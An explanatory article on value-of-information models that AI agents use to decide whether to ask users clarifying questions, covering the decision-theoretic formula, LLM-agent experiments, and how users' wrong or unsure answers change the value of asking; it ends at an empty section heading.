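# Assumptions of value-of-information models that real users violate

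## What does a value-of-information model assume about the person who answers?

Value of information (VOI) is a quantity from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. It measures how much better the outcome is expected to be when someone chooses after getting an answer instead of before. Developers of AI agents, which book flights or shop on a user's behalf, use it to decide whether an agent should ask a clarifying question about what the user wants or act on its best guess. Agents face this choice with nearly every request because people leave things out. Someone who types "book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday" has not said whether a refundable ticket matters more than a low price. Asking takes the user's time and patience, but a wrong guess leaves the user with the wrong ticket. A VOI model expresses both drawbacks in the same units, and the agent asks when the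 expected gain from the answer outweighs the time and patience it takes.

The mathematics is much older than these agents. Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* used utility and subjective probability to analyze "typical sampling problems", such as whether a buyer should pay to inspect part of a shipment before accepting the whole. Five years later, Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* treated information as something whose price a decision-maker can work out before buying it. Decision analysts call the value of a perfect answer the "value of clairvoyance", after an imaginary clairvoyant who knows the true value of anything measurable.

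In a classic value-of-information problem, the unknown is a fact about the world, such as the defect rate of a shipment. That rate is fixed before anyone opens a crate, and opening one does not change it. An agent that asks a user about fares applies the same mathematics to the user's wishes, treating the user as the clairvoyant who already knows the answer.

### The calculation

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set the model out for agents that run on large language models. The agent does not know what the user wants, so it works with a set of possibilities. Write θ for one of them. The agent's belief b gives each θ a probability, and the utility U(θ, a) is the worth of action a to a user who wants θ. The expected utility of an action is its average worth under the belief:

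EU(a | b) = Σ_θ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

An agent that acts now takes the action with the highest expected utility, so the value of acting now is

V(b) = max_a EU(a | b)

Suppose the agent asks question q instead. Each possible answer y would move the belief to a new one, b_y, and the agent would then pick the best action under b_y. Averaging over the answers gives the value of acting after one of them arrives, and VOI is the difference:

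V_post(b, q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) · V(b_y)

VOI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

The net value of asking a question q is VOI(q) − c, where c is the user's time, effort and annoyance, measured in the same units as the outcome. The agent asks when the net value is positive. It also needs an answer model, p(y | q, θ), which is its assumption about how likely each answer y is, given what the user wants, θ. Averaging the answer model over the agent's belief b about θ gives p(y | q, b), the probability the agent assigns to each answer.

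A user wants either a refundable fare (A) or the cheapest fare (B), and the agent gives A a probability p = 0.7 and B the remaining 0.3. A booking that matches the user's wish has a utility of 1, a mismatch has 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.05. Without asking, booking A has an expected utility of 0.7 and booking B has 0.3, so V(b) = 0.7. If the user answers perfectly, the agent books the right fare whether the reply is "refundable" (probability 0.7) or "cheapest" (probability 0.3), and the utility is 1 in both cases. V_post is therefore 1, VOI is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the net value of asking is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the agent should ask.

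All of that 0.3 comes from the cases where the user replies "cheapest", because the agent then switches from a booking worth 0 to one worth 1. When the user replies "refundable", the agent books what it would have booked anyway. Asking subtracts 0.05 every time, but the answer changes the booking only in the three cases out of ten where it contradicts the agent's guess. The calculation therefore depends heavily on the user being right in those cases.

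With perfect answers, VOI in this example is the smaller of p and 1 − p. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.05, the agent asks whenever p is between 0.05 and 0.95. At p = 0.7, asking is better than guessing as long as it lowers the payoff by less than 0.30. VOI also grows in proportion to the value of a match, so if a match were worth 10 instead of 1, the question at p = 0.7 would be worth 3.

The formula also applies when an answer leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the agent asks whether the trip is for work, and expects a yes with probability 0.6. A yes would raise the probability of A to 0.9, and a no would lower it to 0.4. After a yes, the agent books A, with an expected value of 0.9; after a no, it books B, with an expected value of 0.6. The average is 0.78, so VOI is 0.08 and the question is just about worth asking. But if yes and no were equally likely and moved the probability only to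 0.8 and 0.6, the agent would book A either way, so VOI would be zero even though the agent had learned something.

That last case separates VOI from rules that reward any reduction in uncertainty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, the agents that asked questions to reduce uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many as the VOI agent, with about the same correctness.

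### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal agent

If the agent reasons ideally, VOI before the cost is subtracted can be zero but never negative. The best-known proof is in a short 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms traces the result further back, to a version in L. J. Savage's 1954 book and to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey left unpublished in the 1920s.

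The first concerns the shape of V. Each action's expected utility is a straight line in the belief p, with booking A worth p and booking B worth 1 − p. V is the higher of the two lines at each p, so it falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.5 at p = 0.5, then rises back to 1 at p = 1. The maximum of a set of straight lines is convex, meaning a line segment joining any two points on the curve never passes below it.

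The other fact is that the average belief after the answer, weighted by the probability of each answer, equals the belief before the question. By Bayes' rule, the belief after answer y is b_y(θ) = p(y | q, θ) · b(θ) / p(y | q, b). Multiplying by the probability of the answer, p(y | q, b), cancels the denominator. Summing over answers then leaves b(θ), because the probabilities p(y | q, θ) sum to 1 for a given θ. In the fare example, the belief in A goes to 1 with probability 0.7 and to 0 with probability 0.3, which averages to 0.7. If an agent expects its confidence in A to rise whatever the user replies, its confidence should already be higher.

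V is convex and the possible beliefs after the answer average to the present belief b, so the average of V over those later beliefs is at least V(b). This is Jensen's inequality. In the fare example, the line joining the two ends of the curve is at height 1, the curve at p = 0.7 is at height 0.7, and the gap of 0.3 is the VOI. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) bases its whole treatment on the same two facts, a convex value function and later beliefs that average to the prior.

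Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives a version without geometry. Acting now means choosing the one action with the best average result. Acting after an answer means choosing the best action for each answer and then averaging the results, which is never worse because the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that gives each state the tax regime that suits it best cannot end up with less in total than one that imposes a single regime everywhere. An agent who has an answer can always ignore it and book A.

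The guarantee concerns only expectations, so a particular answer may still mislead. The source does not have to be reliable. In Ahmed and Salow's example, a bettor receives a racing tip of doubtful quality. As long as the bettor has some opinion of how often the tipster is right, the tip cannot lower the bettor's expected winnings. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to evidence that shifts a person's probabilities without making anything certain.

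### What the proof needs

Information is "free" only if the decision-maker gives up nothing to get it, including time and other opportunities. The decision-maker must also be a Bayesian and know it. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly on the evidence but then picks the worst available act, and who therefore has no reason to want evidence. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that the answers must come from the distribution the agent expects, because otherwise the agent's later beliefs may not average to its present one. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list further requirements, including that the decision-maker's acts do not change the probabilities of the states.

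Ahmed and Salow question a less obvious assumption, that learners can tell which piece of evidence they have received. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 positions. When the hand is at 53, an observer can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so looking favours "even" when the true position is odd, and it likewise favours "odd" when the true position is even. Anyone who looks and then pays 60 cents for a bet that returns one dollar if the favoured side is right will lose every time. Philosophers dispute whether evidence works like this. The problem hardly arises for an agent whose user clicks either "refundable" or "cheapest", though a long, rambling reply may be more like the clock.

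When a question is put to a person, the most important condition is that it changes only information. As Nguyen-Hien and colleagues state it, the available actions and the value of each stay the same. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello must keep a match dry. When asked for the last time whether he is sure it is dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. Schwarz's example is a choice between a crime novel and a biography. Reading a plot summary first would tell the reader more about the novel but also spoil it.

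Wheeler reports the standard defence of the theorem, which is that such exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. Once that cost is explicit, the problem becomes an ordinary trade-off between the cost and the benefit of a better choice. This works as accounting, but it helps less with an agent that subtracts one fixed c for each question, because the hidden cost depends on what else is available. Suppose the unspoiled crime novel is worth 1, the biography 0.6 and the spoiled novel 0.2. Someone who reads the summary switches to the biography and ends with 0.6, so the hidden cost is 0.4, which is less than the 0.8 by which the novel's value fell. With a better biography, it would be smaller still. The agent can therefore find the cost only by working out how the summary changes each option. One could instead treat the spoiled and unspoiled novels as two different acts, but then asking removes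 an act from the available options, which violates the other half of the condition.

### How language-model agents compute it

Dong and colleagues, from the University of Cambridge and MIT, turned the formula into a working procedure in January 2026, and Dong and colleagues presented it at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July. A language model supplies each ingredient in turn:

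1. The model states a probability for each candidate intent. This is the belief b.
2. It proposes a few questions, five in the guessing games. The questions are yes/no or multiple choice, so that the set of answers is finite.
3. For every question it goes through the candidates and predicts the reply of a user with that intent. Weighting these replies by the belief gives p(y | q, b).
4. The program adds the question and a hypothetical answer to the conversation, and the model states its probabilities afresh. This is b_y.
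5. The program computes each question's VOI and subtracts the cost. If the best net value is positive, the agent asks that question, reads the real reply and begins again; otherwise it acts.

Step 4 differs from the proof because the model does not apply Bayes' rule to its own predicted answers, so the beliefs it would hold after each answer need not average to its current belief. In the fare example, if the model raised its probability for A to 0.8 after either answer to an irrelevant question, V_post would be 0.8 and VOI would be 0.1. The agent would then ask the question despite the 0.05 penalty for asking, even though the answer is useless.

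An agent that drafts its actions instead of choosing from a fixed list may also miss the best action, even after the user answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues bound the possible shortfall when an agent samples K candidate actions and takes the best. In a problem with stakes of 1, if each draft has at least an even chance of being the best action, an agent that writes one draft after the answer may fall short by up to 0.5 on average, more than the 0.3 gained by asking the fare question. With three drafts, the limit falls to 0.125.

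Dong and colleagues tested the method in four domains, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both models from 2025:

- In an animal version of Twenty Questions, the agent had to find one animal among 100, for a reward of 1.
- In medical diagnosis, it had to find one disease among 15, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10.
- In flight recommendation, it saw a user's choices over five rounds and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer.
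- In online shopping, it worked from requests that the researchers had made vague by deleting details such as size and colour.

The researchers compared the VOI agent with agents that never asked questions, asked a fixed number, were prompted to decide for themselves whether to ask, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold. They tuned the fixed number and the threshold for each task, but the VOI agent needed no tuning. By their count, it matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions. Of the four tasks, flight recommendation is closest to the fare example. On that task, with GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the VOI agent asked about one and a half questions on average and scored 0.35, compared with 0.32 for the best rival and 0.17 for never asking.

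In one pair of games, both with a cost of 0.05, the agent needed more confidence before it stopped asking questions when the stakes were higher. In the animal game, it stopped at 55% confidence, with the right animal. In the diagnosis game, it continued past 90% confidence because it estimated that another question was still worth 0.70. Its leading guess at that point, irritable bowel syndrome, was wrong, and four questions later it had moved to the correct diagnosis, constipation.

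The two acknowledged losses came when Dong and colleagues tested Gemini on the two guessing tasks together and raised the penalty for asking a question. The scores are consistent with a bundle of ten animal games and one diagnosis, worth at most 20 points in total.

| Cost per question | VOI agent | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold) |
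| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The value-of-information method also lost by smaller margins in the detailed results for GPT-4.1. On the guessing tasks at a cost of 0.01, it scored 14.14, while a fixed schedule of up to 20 questions scored 14.40. On the shopping task at a cost of 0.05, it scored 0.52, while never asking scored 0.54.

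The bottom row of the table matters most here. An agent with correct estimates asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the cost of asking, so it cannot expect to do worse than an agent that never asks. Unless Gemini was unlucky, its estimates of VOI were too high. This error is harder to see when costs are low, because most questions are then worth asking anyway. Dong and colleagues do not trace the loss to a particular step, but they found that the models' stated probabilities matched their actual accuracy less well in medical diagnosis than in the animal game.

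### Where the user enters

This procedure represents the user as a set of predicted replies. For the animal game, Dong and colleagues prompt the model to mark each animal "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" for a given question. For diagnosis, the model answers for each disease according to its typical presentation. These predictions are based on facts about animals and diseases, so they don't account for a patient who replies differently because they have forgotten a symptom or misunderstand the word "abdominal". The procedure also assigns the same cost to every question, whether it is the first or the fifteenth, which Dong and colleagues call a first-order approximation.

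Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say explicitly that their agent's decisions are optimal only with respect to the fixed user model it plans with. When planning, the agent can also take into account that the user may correct it afterwards. The model assumes that the user's intent exists before the first message and stays the same to the end, and that the user answers any question the agent asks.

A standard VOI model makes five assumptions about the person who answers. Three come from the answer model and two from the formula.

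| Assumption about the user | Where it enters | In the fare example |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | Answer model | The user can tell which fare they want |
| Reports it correctly | Answer model | A user who wants B picks "cheapest" |
| Is consistent | Answer model, across several questions | The same question later gets the same reply |
| Had the preference beforehand | Formula | The user wants A or B before the question arrives |
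| Is unchanged by being asked | Formula | A user who wanted A before the question wants A after it |

The two assumptions in the formula are harder to remove. The first is that the user already has a preference. The belief b(θ) spreads probability over things the user might want, and it has no entry for a user who does not want any of them yet. The second is that the question leaves the preference unchanged. VOI subtracts V(b) from V_post, which assumes that θ and U mean the same in both, so no choice of answer probabilities can describe a user who wanted the cheap fare until the agent mentioned refunds. In the flight task, Dong and colleagues wrote this second assumption into the prompt for two of the rival methods, where the user says "My preferences are fixed". London and Mohseni observe that the classical guarantees assume settled values. They had to prove a separate theorem, in which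 the description of the options itself changes, to cover people who are still working out what they value.

A designer can change the other three assumptions without changing the formula. If a user may not know the answer, the designer can add a third reply, "no idea", with its own probability under A and under B. Handling contradictory replies requires an answer model that covers several questions at once. If a user sometimes clicks the wrong fare, the designer lowers the probability of a correct reply below 1, which reduces the VOI below 0.3.

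## How do wrong answers change the decision to ask?

Many methods for choosing questions assume that every reply is correct. For example, *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) notes in a footnote that people may answer incorrectly or reply "I don't know", but that its method ignores both for simplicity. Whether this matters depends on how often people answer wrongly, which has been measured in few studies.

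### How often people get it wrong

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, counted wrong answers in online shopping. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, chose a product category they knew and read the title and description of a product that the system picked from it at random. The product then disappeared, and the system asked whether different terms were relevant to it, one term at a time. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "not sure". After each answer, the screen showed the system's 16 top-ranked products, and participants could stop at any time.

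In one condition, with 53 participants, the system ignored their replies and updated its ranking with the correct answers from the product description. In the other, with 48 participants, it used their replies, including any mistakes.

| | System used the correct answers | System used the participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 73.1% | 78.3% |
| "Not sure" | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Wrong replies | 17.3% | 12.2% |
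| Questions per product, mean (median) | 11.4 (7) | 21 (14) |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Found the system helpful | 83.9% | 66% |

The group whose mistakes were not corrected made fewer of them but still had a worse experience. Their wrong replies distorted the ranking, so they took longer to find the product and many gave up. Finding or abandoning a product took roughly 80 seconds with corrected answers, at about 7 seconds per reply, and 130 seconds without correction, at about 6 seconds per reply. Wrong answers therefore reduce the net value of asking, because each reply is worth less and the user has to give more of them.

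Zou and colleagues found that a small subset of questions received almost nothing but wrong answers. The error rate varied less between participants, and less still between products, and it did not rise as the conversation went on. Participants spent about as long on wrong answers as on correct ones (7.1 and 6.6 seconds on average), so response time is a poor indicator of a wrong answer.

When nearly everyone gets the same question wrong, the problem is more likely to be the question than the people. The conference version of the paper, *An Empirical Study on Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), shows the screen participants saw. The question asked whether a term was "relevant" to the product, but the instructions told participants to choose "yes" if the term was present in the title and description. The example shown pairs a set of children's chopsticks with the term "rosewood". A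 term can be relevant to chopsticks without appearing in their description, so some of the 17.3% may be sensible replies to a badly worded question.

*Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (Zou, Chen and Kanoulas, 2020), a sister study from the same year, found far fewer errors. It had 21 crowd workers look for 33 products in much the same way. They were right 95% of the time, unsure 3.5% and wrong 1.5%, again judged against the product's description. The most likely reason is that the workers had seen some of the answers beforehand. Besides the picture, title and description, the screen listed terms that the system had extracted from the product's reviews, and the questions were about terms of that kind. The two studies also used different workers, products and wordings, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap the listed terms explain.

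An agent that asks about something the user has just been reading, in the same words, may get correct answers 95% of the time. One that asks about a detail the user has barely noticed should expect a rate closer to 73%. The general public may do even worse, because the product-search study admitted only workers with strong records and dropped anyone who seemed to answer at random. All of these people were also imitating a shopper whose wishes they had read a minute earlier, rather than reporting their own.

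In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), 42 people played a cooperative version of Battleship in pairs. One player hunted for hidden ships, while the other could see the whole board but could reply only "yes" or "no". Despite seeing the board, the second players answered only 92.5% of 931 questions correctly. Accuracy was similar for questions that depended on earlier moves (91.9%) and for the rest (92.8%). The researchers removed questions whose correct answer their annotators disagreed about, so these figures leave out the most ambiguous ones.

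### What this does to the fare question

Answer accuracy, r, is the probability that an answer matches what the user wants. We assume r is the same for users who want the refundable fare (A) and users who want the cheapest (B). In the product-search study's corrected condition, 73.1 of every 90.4 "yes" or "no" replies were right, which gives r = 0.81.

Suppose 70 of 100 users want A and 30 want B. An agent that never asks books A for everyone and is right 70 times. If it asks and follows the answers, it correctly books B for 24.3 of the 30 users who want it. But 13.3 of the 70 users who want A reply "cheapest" by mistake, so the agent gets their bookings wrong. The net gain is 24.3 − 13.3 = 11 correct bookings per 100 users, so VOI is 0.11, compared with 0.30 for perfect answers.

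An agent that follows every answer is right with probability r, and one that books A regardless is right with probability p. The agent can do whichever is better, so when p is at least one half,

VOI = max(0, r − p)

The error rate reduces the question's value by the same amount, so answers that are wrong 19% of the time lower it from 0.30 to 0.11, a loss of nearly two thirds. Here, the question has no value once r falls to 0.7 or below, because the answer is then no more reliable than the agent's own guess. At r = 0.65, the reply "cheapest" would still raise the agent's belief in B from 0.30 to 0.44, but B would remain the less likely fare and the agent would book A as before.

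The values below are calculated from the measured rates. They assume that a "not sure" reply tells the agent nothing, so the agent books A. The actual value of such a reply is discussed later.

| Source of the error rate | Correct | "Not sure" | Wrong | VOI of the fare question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect answers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Zou and colleagues, recommender study | 95% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.27 |
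| Grand and colleagues, Battleship | 92.5% | not offered | 7.5% | 0.23 |
| Zou and colleagues, participants' answers used | 78.3% | 9.5% | 12.2% | 0.15 |
| Zou and colleagues, correct answers used | 73.1% | 9.6% | 17.3% | 0.10 |

If asking reduces utility by 0.05, the agent should still ask in every row, though in the last row this halves the gain from 0.10 to 0.05. Wrong answers have a larger effect on how often asking is worthwhile. With r = 0.81, the agent asks only when p is between 0.24 and 0.76, instead of between 0.05 and 0.95.

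### When one mistake is commoner than the other

Users who want A and users who want B need not err equally often. Let s be the probability that someone who wants B says so, and f the probability that someone who wants A says "cheapest" by mistake. The first group gives the agent its rescues and the second its spoiled bookings:

VOI = max(0, (1 − p)·s − p·f)

Asking can turn out badly when the question is whether a finished plan will do, as *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows. The experiment gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or renting an apartment. Each decision came with three stated requirements, which stayed on screen beside the assistant's plan. Every participant saw one sound plan and two that each broke a requirement, for instance a lock that would take two weeks to install when the deadline was one week. They could accept the plan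 or mark the parts they wanted changed. Half had first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences.

Participants accepted 39% of the flawed plans unchanged when the assistant had asked nothing, and 52% when it had asked questions first. For sound plans, the figures were 61% and 76%. These responses can be treated as replies to a confirmation request from an agent that is 70% sure its plan is sound, with equal stakes. After clarifying questions, people objected to 48% of flawed plans and 24% of sound ones, so the formula gives 0.3 × 0.48 − 0.7 × 0.24, which is below zero. A bare "accept" or "change it" would therefore have zero VOI for this agent. The result is the same with the figures for people who had answered no questions.

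Some participants objected to a sound plan because they preferred another option, and they could write down what they wanted. The agent can learn much more from a written objection than from a click. But Zheng and colleagues found that participants named the broken requirement in their written requests for only 38% of flawed plans without clarifying questions and 30% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

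### When one mistake costs more than the other

The rule that an answer must be more reliable than the agent's own guess holds only when both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose an agent clearing disk space finds a folder of old drafts and puts the probability that the user wants it deleted at 0.9. Wrongly deleting the folder is a loss of 20, because the user has to redo the work, while wrongly keeping it is a loss of 1 for the wasted space.

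If the agent doesn't ask, deleting the folder has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and keeping it has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent therefore keeps the folder, even though it is 90% sure the user wants it gone. A perfect answer would reduce the expected loss from 0.9 to zero, so the value of information (VOI) is 0.9.

With r = 0.81, an agent that follows the answer goes wrong only when the answer is wrong, which happens with probability 0.19. In those cases it deletes what it should keep or keeps what it should delete, at an average loss of 0.9 + 2 = 2.9. The expected loss after asking is 0.19 × 2.9 = 0.55, and VOI is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. In general, if the agent's best action now has an expected loss of ℓ₁ and the alternative one of ℓ₂,

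VOI = max(0, ℓ₁ − (1 − r)(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂))

The agent is 90% sure and the answer is only 81% reliable, yet the question is worth seven times its cost of 0.05. For two fares at the same odds, it would be worth nothing. The folder case differs because the agent's confidence was never enough to act on. It was keeping the folder out of caution, and a moderately reliable answer is enough to make it take the action it already thought the user probably wanted. An answer's accuracy must exceed ℓ₂/(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂), which is 0.69 for the folder and p when the stakes are equal.

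Asking lowers the expected loss but introduces a risk of destroying the user's work. An agent that keeps everything never does this, while one that asks and follows the answers wrongly deletes the folder in 1.9% of cases. Those cases account for 0.38 of the remaining loss of 0.55. If the drafts were worth more than about 38, the agent should keep them even after the user says "delete", so there would be no point in asking this one question.

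### Why noise never adds value

In these examples, less accurate answers are always worth less. If a clerk passes on a user's perfect answers but reverses 19 in every 100 at random, the agent receives answers with r = 0.81. Statisticians call the degraded version a garbling of the original, meaning that the clerk's errors may depend on the answer received but not on anything else about what the user wants. The statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that a garbled answer is never worth more than the original, whatever the agent believes beforehand and whatever is at stake.

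An agent with the original answer could reverse it at random with the same odds as the clerk and act on the result, so it can always do at least as well as an agent with the garbled answer. Reversing about 13.5% of the Battleship players' replies, for example, would lower their accuracy from 92.5% to 81%, so the less accurate replies cannot be more valuable in any decision. This assumes that the agent knows how unreliable the answers are, since an agent with the wrong r can lose by asking.

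Conversely, if one kind of answer is worth at least as much as another in every possible decision, the second is a garbling of the first. For many pairs of questions, neither answer is a garbling of the other, so no single accuracy figure can rank them for every decision. Suppose the agent can ask about fares in two ways. "Would you like to be able to cancel?" gets a yes from everyone who wants a refundable ticket, but also from 40% of those who would choose the cheapest ticket once they saw the prices. "Would you like the lowest price?" gets a yes from everyone who wants the cheapest ticket and from 40% of those who want a refundable one.

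For an agent that gives A a probability of 0.7, the question about cancelling is worth 0.18 and the question about price is worth 0.02. If the agent leans towards B by the same margin, the two values swap. A wrong answer that matches the agent's guess does no harm, because the agent would have made that booking anyway. An agent that leans towards the refundable fare should therefore prefer the wording whose wrong answers favour that fare.

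### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The value of the fare question stays at zero as r rises from 0.5, a coin toss, to 0.7. Above 0.7, it rises by 0.01 for each percentage point increase in r. In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that this slow start is common. Under fairly general conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value, so a small amount is not worth buying if it costs anything.

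The fare example has a flat stretch because there are only two bookings, and a weak answer doesn't change which one is better. The stretch vanishes only when p is exactly 0.5, where the agent has no favourite and any informative answer decides the choice. With a continuous choice, the value starts rising as soon as r exceeds 0.5, but very slowly at first. Suppose an agent must set a hotel budget, the user's ideal is equally likely to be 100 or 200 euros, and the loss grows with the square of the miss. If a miss of 100 euros loses 1, the VOI is (r − 0.5)². A perfect answer is worth 0.25. An answer with r = 0.6 is a fifth of the way from a coin toss to certainty, but it is worth only 0.01, a twenty-fifth as much.

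A designer who improves a confusing question may therefore see no benefit at first. Raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 changes nothing for the fare agent, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 is worth 0.20.

### Mistakes that depend on what is at stake

So far the error rate has been constant, so that someone is as likely to slip over a valuable folder as over two similar tickets. Much of the research on preferences assumes instead that people slip mainly when it hardly matters. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) gives the usual formula, the logistic choice model. A user who sees several options, each worth u_i to them, picks option i with probability

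e^(u_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(u_j/τ)

The "temperature" τ sets how erratic the user is. With two options, only the gap between their values matters, and the probability of picking the worse one is 1/(1 + e^(gap/τ)). Setting τ to 0.69 gives a 19% error rate when the gap is 1, as in the fare example. The two models then agree about the fares and about little else:

| Gap between the options | Average loss at a constant 19% error rate | Logistic error rate | Average loss with logistic errors |
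|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 46% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 19% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.07% | 0.004 |
| 20 | 3.80 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The average loss grows in proportion to the stakes when the error rate is constant, but with logistic errors it never exceeds 0.28τ, about 0.19 here. This is because, as the stakes rise, the chance of a mistake falls faster than the loss from each mistake grows.

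The value of asking the folder question depends on how wrong answers are modelled. Under the logistic model, users who want the drafts kept almost never say "delete", because the gap in value between the right and wrong answers is 20. For users who want the drafts deleted, the gap is 1 and they err 19% of the time, but their mistakes only waste disk space. The VOI is therefore 0.73, more than twice the 0.35 under a constant error rate.

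The logistic model also changes which question is best. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a household robot that wants to know how fast to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. A method that simply tries to halve the possibilities would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct reply would rule out half the range, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. The researchers also proved that one popular method, taken literally, is satisfied with a question whose options are all identical. They chose questions by information gain instead:

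information gain = (the robot's uncertainty about the reply) − (the person's own uncertainty about the reply)

When the options are nearly equal, both terms are large and cancel each other out. The best question is one that the person can answer without hesitation but whose answer the robot cannot predict. Bıyık and colleagues tested such questions in simulations and in a study with a real robot. People rated them as easier, and in the simulations the robot also learned faster.

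In a choice query, the system shows several options and asks the user to pick a favourite. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that if users choose without error, the set of options that makes the best question is also the best set to recommend. In the fare example, an agent that shows both tickets to a user who never chooses wrongly is asking its question and making its offer at the same time, and the click is worth 1 either way.

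If errors are constant and r is 0.65, letting the click decide gives the right ticket 65% of the time, whereas an agent that treats the click as weak evidence books A whichever ticket the user clicks and is right 70% of the time. Logistic errors do less harm, because a user who clicks on the wrong ticket has usually picked one that is almost as good. Viappiani and Boutilier give worst-case guarantees for both kinds of error, and later work has often assumed logistic errors. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), on advising people how to get an automated decision such as a loan refusal reversed, makes this assumption when building its choice sets. *qEUBO* (2023), a method for finding someone's favourite option through a series of choices, estimates the noise level from the replies instead of fixing it in advance.

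The logistic model suits a user who understands the options and is torn between them, but it does not easily explain the errors in the studies above. The shoppers' mistakes clustered in particular questions, which suggests that the wording was at fault. The Battleship players were reporting facts rather than choosing between close options, and about half of the people in the planning experiment accepted plans that broke a requirement displayed next to them. Someone who misreads "delete the drafts" as "delete the duplicates" does not know that 20 is at stake, so the size of the loss cannot make the error less likely. However, none of these participants would have suffered much from a mistake, and people may well read more carefully when the files are their own.

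A cautious designer can add a small constant rate of slips to the logistic errors. For the folder, the relevant rate is how often someone who wants it kept says "delete". Each percentage point of such slips lowers the VOI by about 0.02, so a 2% rate would reduce it to 0.69.

### Fewer questions or more

Wrong answers can lead an agent to ask either fewer or more questions, depending on its initial beliefs. Noise makes each answer less valuable, which is a reason to ask less, but it also leaves more to find out after each answer, which is a reason to ask more.

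Here r is still 0.81 and a question costs 0.05. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.9 would ask a perfect user, since the VOI of 0.10 exceeds the cost. With a real user, it books A without asking, because the answer would be less reliable than its own guess. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.7 asks either user. It stops after one answer from a perfect user, but with a real user it stops only if the reply is "refundable", which raises its belief in A to 0.91. If the reply is "cheapest", which happens 38% of the time, the agent gives B a probability of only 0.65. A second question is then worth 0.81 − 0.65 = 0.16, which exceeds the cost, so the agent asks again.

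The same thing happens in the folder example. After the user answers "delete" once, the agent would delete, but there is still a 2.5% chance that the user wants the drafts. A second question is therefore worth 0.23, though it would be worth nothing if the user's answers were always right.

The increase from 11.4 to 21 questions in the product search shows the same effect with real shoppers. Grand and colleagues provide a way to estimate how large the effect should be. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the most that a truthful "yes" or "no" can convey. If 10% of replies are wrong, a question can yield at most 0.531 bits. The same calculation gives about 0.39 bits at the error rates of the shoppers whose answers counted, including "not sure" replies, so these shoppers would need at least 2.6 times as many questions to convey the same amount of information. They answered only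 1.8 times as many, and the share who stopped because they had found the product was half as large.

An agent that values questions one at a time can miss the benefit of asking two. When p and r are both 0.7, one answer is worth nothing, because even a reply of "cheapest" leaves the two fares tied. Two replies of "cheapest" would raise the probability of B to 0.7 and change the booking, so the pair of questions is worth 0.084. If the agent asks the second question only when the first reply is "cheapest", it expects to ask 1.42 questions, at a total cost of 0.071. Asking is therefore better than booking A straight away by 0.013. The method of Dong and colleagues looks only one question ahead, so it would value the first question at zero and never ask it.

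This works only if a first mistake doesn't make a second more likely. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) states that assumption explicitly, and a user who has misunderstood the word "refundable" violates it. Looking further ahead also takes a lot of computation. Grand and colleagues, whose Battleship agents also plan one step ahead, point out that planning over longer sequences belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method, and they found that one step worked well in their game. Planning one step ahead works less well near the flat stretch, where an agent can skip two questions that are worth asking together because neither is worth anything alone.

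## What happens when the agent misjudges how reliable the answers are?

VOI = max(0, r − p) never falls below zero, because an agent that knows r can ignore an answer that is less reliable than its own guess. If the agent misjudges r, the value can be negative. The agent uses the accuracy it assumes, r̂, to decide whether to ask and whether to follow the reply, but the number of correct bookings depends on the real accuracy, r.

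### Trusting answers too much

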